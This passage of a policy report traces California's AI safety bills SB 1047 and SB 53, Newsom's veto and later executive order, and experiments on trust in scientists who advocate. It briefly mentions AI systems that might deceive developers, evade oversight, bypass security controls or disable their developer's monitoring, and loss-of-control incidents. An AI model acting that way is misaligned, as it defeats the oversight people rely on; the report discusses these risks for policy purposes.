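The committee accepted some of the opponents' criticisms of the drafting but agreed with supporters about the danger. Its staff complained of "misconception" about the bill but also fixed several of the clauses that critics had attacked. Wiener promised to keep working on whistleblower protections and the structure of the new board, and the final text expanded both.

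### The August amendments

Legislators softened the bill on August 15, before it reached the full Assembly. Two of the changes, to the perjury clause and the legal standard, mainly responded to misreadings of the bill.

Supporters gave up little in these concessions, because developers' duties stayed nearly the same. Wiener may only have wanted to end the argument, and removing a clause does that faster than explaining it. But people who had believed the jail claim could take the deletion as proof that they had been right.

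The new minimum for fine-tuning and the revised shutdown duty fixed defects that critics had correctly identified. Opponents had also attacked the Frontier Model Division as an unaccountable bureaucracy, but if Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund was right, legislators removed it because of the state's budget and Anthropic's doubts, not because of that criticism.

### Anthropic's two letters

Organizations that lobby in Sacramento can register positions between support and opposition, such as "support if amended". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had registered that position by June, and Anthropic took it in July in a letter asking for extensive changes.

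The largest request was to end what Anthropic called "broad pre-harm enforcement", according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article in The Nation. Anthropic proposed a "deterrence model" in which developers would write safety plans as they saw fit. If a plan fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. This would let safety methods improve without new legislation, but it relies on developers fearing a lawsuit that might come only after thousands of people had died. Wiener told Lovely that he liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm.

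The final text was a slightly odd compromise. As the privacy committee summarized the June text, a court could order a company to stop using a model, or delete it, only after harm or an imminent threat, while fines had no such condition. The final bill reversed this, requiring harm or an imminent threat for fines but not for court orders. Anthropic had won on fines but lost some ground on court orders.

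Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote again on August 21, this time to Newsom. He said that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this and still had concerns about parts of the text.

This was unusual evidence because Anthropic expected the bill to apply to it. When a company that would pay for the audits and tests says it can live with them, it is more believable about their cost than a sponsor that would pay nothing or a trade association that opposes most regulation. The July letter also made it hard to claim that the company had supported the bill from the start out of loyalty to its allies, because the letter had disappointed safety groups. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that safety colleagues were "annoyed" by it.

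Anthropic still had a stake in the outcome. It had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon and belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. It also stood to gain if the law forced competitors to do safety work that it already did. By August it was partly judging its own amendments. Its policy chief, Jack Clark, had said in 2023 that corporate incentives were "horrendously warped, including ours". The second letter is good evidence that a company like Anthropic could bear the costs, but weaker evidence that the bill would have prevented a disaster.

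Amodei's letter probably changed few votes in the legislature, where the bill had been passing easily. He had addressed it to Newsom, who vetoed the bill anyway.

### Members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, represents much of Silicon Valley. In August she wrote that the bill was premature because "the science surrounding AI safety is still in its infancy", and that it was "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks. Her concern about timing was reasonable, since tests for dangerous abilities were immature, but she misdescribed the bill's focus, because its definition of critical harm included harms far less severe than human extinction.

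Lovely adds that Lofgren had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from large technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter was a lawyer at Google. Those are reasons to check her claims carefully, but they don't affect the state of safety science, on which many researchers agreed with her.

Eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, then asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Two years later, Pho called the request unusual, since members of Congress have no vote on state legislation. Nancy Pelosi then called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed" in an August 16 statement. Both the request and the statement came within about a day of the August amendments, so they largely addressed a version of the bill that legislators had just changed.

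State legislators mostly ignored the letters. The Assembly passed the bill less than two weeks later, with most Democrats voting for it. The letters may have mattered more to Newsom, a San Francisco Democrat with national ambitions, because Pelosi's call for caution would have made a veto look less like a favor to industry. This is speculation, and he did not mention Pelosi or the letter when he explained the veto.

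### The veto message

Newsom gave three main reasons for the veto in his message, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted much of it in its 2025 analysis of SB 53. He said the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also said it ignored whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

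The second reason closely matches the opponents' case. The Chamber of Commerce had complained in June that the bill "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications", and Andreessen Horowitz, Li and several other academics had made similar arguments. The third reason resembles Lofgren's point that the science was immature.

Newsom's first reason for the veto matched neither side's main argument. Opponents had mostly complained that the bill covered too much, and supporters had used the $100 million minimum to reassure startups. Newsom treated that minimum as a gap in public protection. His concern was reasonable, because computing gets cheaper and only the legislature could have lowered the dollar threshold. The privacy committee's staff had raised the problem in June, writing that a model trained with a tenth of the bill's computing threshold might one day cause critical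 harm.

Newsom also accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. He thus rejected OpenAI's argument that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government, and the trade associations' argument that the harms were imaginary. He did not repeat the opponents' most exaggerated claims, such as those about jail and the kill switch, or predict that companies would leave.

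The governor described the bill less carefully when he wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill would have required a company to assess a covered model for critical harm before releasing it, whatever the model's planned use, but it set no rules for functions such as summarizing an email.

The veto message may not show everything that persuaded Newsom. Governors write veto messages to justify decisions, and this one leaves out at least one worry he had expressed in public. Twelve days earlier, at the software company Salesforce's annual conference, he had said that he feared the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers, whom the message does not mention. The lobbyists close to him, the appeals from Congress and his likely presidential campaign could all have influenced him, but so could an honest belief that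 the bill was badly designed. The published evidence is not enough to tell which of these mattered.

The law Newsom signed the following year casts some doubt on the reasons he gave for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 also covers models by the computing power used to train them, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of how people use them. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is also harder to adapt, because a state department can only recommend new thresholds to the legislature, whereas an agency would have set them under SB 1047. SB 53 was therefore no better by the tests in his veto message. But it was much less demanding, and it followed a report that Newsom had commissioned, and either difference could explain why he signed it.

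### The governor's working group

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom turned to academics for help with a replacement. Li, UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the resulting Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Carnegie's commentary on SB 1047 had been one of the most balanced, but Li was the bill's best-known academic critic.

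Just after vetoing the bill, Newsom picked Fei-Fei Li, one of its prominent opponents, to help work out what should replace it. He gave no equal role to a prominent supporter such as Bengio or Russell. Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned for the veto, had invested in Li's company. People in 2024 could reasonably have expected the resulting report to play down the risks.

In its June 2025 report, the group warned that sufficiently capable AI systems might deceive their developers and get around oversight, and concluded that companies needed safety controls on internal testing as well as on released products. It compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer, to explain why developers should have to disclose their own risk assessments. These conclusions, uncomfortable for the industry, are the best evidence that Li's interests did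 not dictate the result.

The group's advice on regulation was more mixed. It told policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. Critics of SB 1047 could welcome that advice. The group also warned against relying on a single threshold and wanted the state to be able to change both the numbers and the kinds of measure it used. Both sides could cite this point, since Wiener's bill had allowed the numbers to change but kept computing power and cost as the measures.

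In Pielke's terms, the group came close to being an honest broker. It set out principles that several different laws could satisfy and left the choice to legislators. But it recommended a direction, and a governor with his own position on the issue chose its leaders. Its influence may even have depended on Li's reputation as an opponent of SB 1047. Neither Newsom nor the industry could easily dismiss the group's warning of growing risks as the view of activists, because a critic of the bill had helped write it.

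In November 2026 Anthropic's chief global affairs officer was Tino Cuéllar, apparently the same Cuéllar, who uses that nickname. If so, a job he took after writing the report is poor evidence that the report was biased, but it is an example of the same few people moving between advising the state and working for the companies it regulates.

### How SB 53 used the report

Wiener adopted the report quickly. In July 2025 he expanded SB 53 and credited the working group's recommendations for the new provisions in the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (Senator Scott Wiener). He praised the group's leaders as some of the world's leading AI experts, although one of them had helped to defeat SB 1047.

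Several parts of the law follow the report closely. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The working group wanted companies to report incidents and the public to be able to as well, and SB 53 lets both report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In response to the group's concern about models used inside companies, developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from that use.

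Legislators weakened or removed other parts of the bill before the final vote. The group had discussed independent evaluation, and the bill at one stage required outside audits from 2030, but the final version did not require them. Legislators also cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections, and counted some kinds of incident only if they caused actual harm. The committee said the changes answered opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, similarly attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Chamber of Commerce still wanted changes.

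Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He and Wiener could both cite the working group's report, but the law followed it most closely on disclosure by companies and least closely on outside verification of what they disclosed.

### Newsom's change of course in 2026

SB 53 failed its first large test when state officials concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. This is probably partly because the bill was narrowed in 2025. The final law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack caused neither. A version that counted loss of control by itself might have covered the hack.

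In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it would do little about a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring without reaching another company, or one that could help design a weapon.

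Wiener thought the hack proved that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. Newsom did not say so, but on September 18 he asked for several of the things he had vetoed. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave state agencies until November 16 to advise him on four changes to the law:

1. Independent inspectors based inside the companies that develop the most advanced models.
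2. Independent checks of the safety documents those companies must file.
3. A "kill switch" for the most advanced models, which independent bodies would test regularly.
4. A wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, including loss of control.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that some of these ideas came from the vetoed bill and that Newsom was responding to growing public alarm. One was the kill switch, a phrase opponents had used in 2024 to frighten open-source developers. In 2026 the governor's staff presented it as an achievement in the headline of a press release. The order does not explain how a switch would reach copies of a model that other people had downloaded, which was the serious question in 2024.

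Newsom also wrote in the order that California had "32 of the top 50 private AI companies". The word "private" makes this more accurate than the figure in his veto message. The number had not changed in two years, which could mean that California kept its share under SB 53 or that nobody had updated the figure.

Newsom named four outside experts to advise on the recommendations in a press release titled *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). They were Jason Goldman, a former White House digital official, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. None had led the earlier working group. The new panel was further from an honest broker than that group, because the order had already listed the measures to consider. Nelson said the order asked the right questions, "not whether to govern AI,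 but how".

The state published the recommendations on November 18. The table compares them with the two bills, using summaries from *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) and a CalMatters article that the news site Lost Coast Outpost reprinted as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

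| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developer writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care | Developer writes and publishes its own plan | State sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Independent testing during training, development and use |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty | Developers must show that they can do it, and the state may order it |
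| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Adds contractors and former employees |
| AI that designs AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | State may limit it |

On most of these subjects the recommendations are stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed. They also address a weakness in SB 1047, which would have had each developer hire its own auditor. An employee of METR, which tests models for AI companies, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel wanted California to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

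The change is some evidence that Newsom meant what he wrote in 2024. He had asked for evidence, and in the September 2026 order he cited hacks by AI agents and apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons. But the public was also far more worried by then, and he was widely expected to run for president against a record of federal inaction that he criticized in every announcement. He would probably have signed the same order if he had been following only the voters.

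The recommendations are not law. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Wiener is unlikely to be the author this time because he won the November election to succeed Pelosi in Congress, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported.

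## Experiments on trust in researchers who advocate

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how the fight over SB 1047 changed people's trust in those who took part. The polls on the bill mainly measured support for it, and even the joint poll could not isolate the effect of naming the people on each side. But researchers have run controlled experiments on similar questions, mostly about climate scientists, political endorsements and industry-funded studies. Typically, they give randomly chosen groups texts that differ in one detail, such as the author's employer, and compare how much each group trusts the text.

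### Scientists who argue for a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 adults in the United States a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, along with one of his Facebook posts. The post had six versions, ranging from a plain report of a finding to support for a particular policy. Readers found Wilson about equally credible in five of them, and less credible only when he called for more nuclear power plants. One of the researchers describes the experiment in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, published in The Conversation.

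The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result. But in the publisher's announcement of the study, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), he warned that it was not "a green light" for scientists to speak without thinking about the repercussions.

*Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021) reported that 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought climate researchers should advocate specific policies. Respondents considered a hypothetical scientist who did this to be less objective but more likely to be acting in society's interest, and no less honest or trustworthy. An average credibility score can hide these differences, because a gain in perceived goodwill offsets a loss in perceived objectivity.

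A Dutch experiment compared two of Pielke's roles. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) showed 996 people an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. For half of them, the professor was an issue advocate who told everyone to get rid of their tiles and said the government should do more. For the others, he was a "science arbiter", Pielke's term for an expert who answers factual questions without recommending anything. The advocate scored slightly higher on credibility, but all the group averages were between 5.1 and 5.3 on a seven-point scale. He did best on questions about whether he was sensitive and cared about society.

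That result is weak evidence that advocacy improves credibility. The advocate also mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden, so readers may have liked his personal tone or that he followed his own advice. Few people object to gardens, as the researchers acknowledge, yet readers who worried little about climate change trusted the advocate slightly less than the neutral professor, while worried readers trusted him slightly more. Advocacy did not make readers feel more called to act.

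Protest, a more confrontational form of advocacy, also did little harm. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron surveyed nearly 3,000 Americans about a legal march and an act of civil disobedience, according to Euronews (2025). In some versions a scientist endorsed or joined the action, and in others only ordinary citizens took part. They found that joining a protest did not reduce the credibility of the scientist or of environmental scientists in general. They added that such protests may achieve less than their supporters hope.

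*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a review by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines scientists' credibility. Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change* adds that the effects tend to be modest in either direction.

AI researchers may have less trust to lose than climate scientists do. University of Pennsylvania researchers surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that people trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences, according to *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. An AI scientist who warns about those consequences might gain trust by agreeing with the audience, but a survey about the whole field can't show whether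 that happens.

### Endorsements and party politics

Taking a side in an election damages trust much more. Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 for *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*. Half read that the scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president the previous year, and the others read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers the 3,885 who favored either Biden or Donald Trump.

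News of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and in its impartiality by 0.63, which are large effects for a short message. Zhang also offered all participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. The news lowered the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s article by 14.2 percentage points, from 37.1 percent. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by about 0.1 standard deviations, and their trust in its impartiality did not clearly change. The endorsement does not seem to have changed anyone's view of the candidates.

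Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened, so some of the loss came from surprise. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. Zhang tested people once and could not tell how long these effects lasted.

Zhang attributes the contrast with Kotcher's results to the degree of advocacy. On Donner's scale, supporting a policy is a milder form of advocacy than supporting a tactic for achieving it, such as voting for a candidate or joining a protest. The protest experiment counts against this explanation, since civil disobedience is also a tactic and did not damage the scientists' credibility. Party politics explains the difference better, because a Trump supporter could read *Nature*'s endorsement as a sign that the journal was on the other side.

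The nuclear result in Kotcher's experiment suggests a similar mechanism that doesn't involve political parties. Van Sebille and colleagues compare the result with *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) and conclude that advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility only when the policy is very specific or highly controversial. Specificity alone can't explain the nuclear result, because Wilson kept his credibility when he supported another specific policy, limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. Readers may have disliked nuclear power, or may not have expected a climate scientist to recommend it.

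Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, tested finer degrees of partisanship. They showed 1,700 Americans fictional profiles of academics whose Twitter posts, based on real ones, ranged from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic. The table gives the penalties compared with a politically neutral scientist.

| Scientist's posts | Loss of credibility | Fall in willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
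|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

The researchers obtained the same main results with another 2,000 people. Respondents mostly penalized scientists from the opposing party. The researchers also asked 128 scientists to predict the penalty, and they expected a larger one than the experiment had shown.

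### Financial interests

People react differently to a researcher's financial interest than to a researcher's opinion, because the opinion may come from studying the subject. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of the American public. Learning that an economics paper's authors had a conflict of interest reduced trust in its findings by 28 percent on average. The effect varied greatly with the kind of conflict, and an earlier draft of the paper reported a larger effect for private interests than for public ones. The researchers also counted professional and ideological stakes as conflicts.

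Barrios and colleagues also estimated that readers value a conflicted paper 39 percent less than one without a conflict. This figure is probably higher than the first because readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted, so they value every paper a little less before they learn anything about its authors. Disclosure, as economists now practice it, does not eliminate this difference. It may still be working as intended, since it is supposed to let readers adjust for bias, and that adjustment lowers trust.

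Experiments with doctors have given mixed results. The physician Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent summaries of drug trials to about 500 internists, and 269 responded. MDedge, a news site for doctors, reported that respondents were "32% less likely" to prescribe a drug when the summary disclosed industry funding than when it named no funder. The figure probably refers to odds, in which case a doctor with a 50 percent chance of prescribing the drug would have had about a 40 percent chance after reading that industry had funded the trial.

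The internists recognized which trials were more rigorous, but industry funding reduced their trust in rigorous and weak trials by about the same amount. If a company pays for a careful trial, doctors who react this way will partly ignore good evidence.

Other doctors hardly reacted to disclosures. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a randomized trial with general practitioners, which found no evidence that disclosure greatly changed their confidence in a study's conclusions. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated a fictitious drug trial as about equally reliable with and without a note on industry funding. Psychiatrists who met drug company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible than their colleagues did. A short disclosure in an abstract is easy to miss, and some readers may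 have grown used to such notes.

### Officials and journalists as the audience

Most of these experiments tested the general public or doctors. Legislators, their staff and the governor decided the fate of SB 1047, and they heard about it partly from journalists. Some of the research covers similar groups.

In *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe* (2016), Doberstein asked 701 policy analysts in four Canadian provincial governments to rate the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and a tax policy, and randomly changed the named source for many of the summaries. Doberstein's *Do Think Tanks Matter*, in Public Health Post, gives two examples from British Columbia, the first province. Crediting a paper from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, to University of Toronto academics almost quadrupled the odds that an analyst would choose a higher credibility rating. Crediting a paper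 by Toronto economists to a left-wing think tank cut the odds by 68 percent.

On average, analysts trusted academics most, think tanks less and advocacy groups least. Analysts in three more provinces gave similar answers in *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), again rating sources that seemed ideological much lower. Doberstein thought officials were sensible to be wary of advocates, but worried that they were giving academics "a free pass" and paying too little attention to the content.

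Legislators seem wary of lobbyists too. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures, in which three lobbyists gave legislators policy information. There was no evidence that the information changed the legislators' positions, but the same information did influence them when it came from a member of the legislative staff.

In a 2012 survey of 862 American legislators, only 6 percent said that testimony at hearings changed their votes (*Legislative decision-making can be influenced by testimony*, Washington University in St. Louis, 2015). Most said it made them more aware of an issue or led them to look into it further, and that knowledgeable presenters with unbiased information had the most effect. Politicians may not like to admit that a witness changed their mind, so the true share could be higher.

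Alabrese and colleagues also asked 135 journalists from several countries to rate the invented scientists. The journalists rated the Republican scientists 33 percent less credible than neutral ones, and were 40 percent less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The differences for Democrats were 5 and 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the journalists were liberal, and the conservative ones were similarly biased in the other direction.

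None of this research involved California legislators or an AI bill. Sacramento officials meet the same lobbyists for years, hear from both sides and can ask questions, while a participant in an experiment usually reads one text by a stranger. SB 1047 also divided Democrats, so the large partisan effects apply to it only loosely.

### The sponsor, the investor and the professor

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund belonged to the type of organization that Doberstein's analysts trusted least. Its openness about taking sides probably helped, since people lose less trust in a group when they expect it to do so. The Center for AI Safety was at greater risk of losing trust, because someone who knew it only for its research and the extinction statement could have been surprised to learn about its lobbying arm. If Zhang's results carry over, other AI safety researchers would have lost trust too,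 but much less than the center.

Hendrycks's divestment removed a financial interest, but he still had the kind of professional and ideological stake that Barrios and colleagues count as a conflict. They also compared conflicted with unconflicted authors, which doesn't show how much people trust someone who gives up a stake after complaints.

The fund's best way to influence legislators was probably through committee staff. The privacy committee's staff quoted the extinction statement in their analysis, where legislators may have trusted it more than in a lobbyist's letter. Opponents could also reach legislators through staff, as the Chamber of Commerce did with its complaint about certifying untrained models.

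Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had a private financial interest, which tends to make readers trust a source less. But legislators knew that venture firms invest in AI, so they had probably discounted the firms' claims from the start. Discounting every claim from an interested source is a poor way to find out who is right. Kesselheim's internists, for example, marked down good trials along with bad ones. Legislators who dismissed Andreessen Horowitz's August letter because of its source would have been right to doubt its claim about anyone who modifies a model, but would have missed its sound point about fine-tuning costs.

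Investors and trade groups could avoid some of this distrust by quoting professors, as the Chamber did with Li's op-ed. Professors had the most credibility, and those who signed letters for or against the bill probably kept most of it. Cologna and colleagues' findings suggest that they may have seemed less objective but no less honest. The main risk was the loss of credibility seen in Kotcher's nuclear case, because SB 1047 was also a specific and disputed policy. Legislators who already had a view on the bill may have thought less of professors who disagreed with them.

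These experiments make the omission of Li's company from her op-ed more important, because it let readers give her the full credibility of an academic. Some would have trusted her less if Fortune had mentioned World Labs, although the trials with doctors show that disclosure can also have almost no effect. Professors with undisclosed interests benefit most from this credibility, because officials check academics' interests less carefully than lobbyists'.
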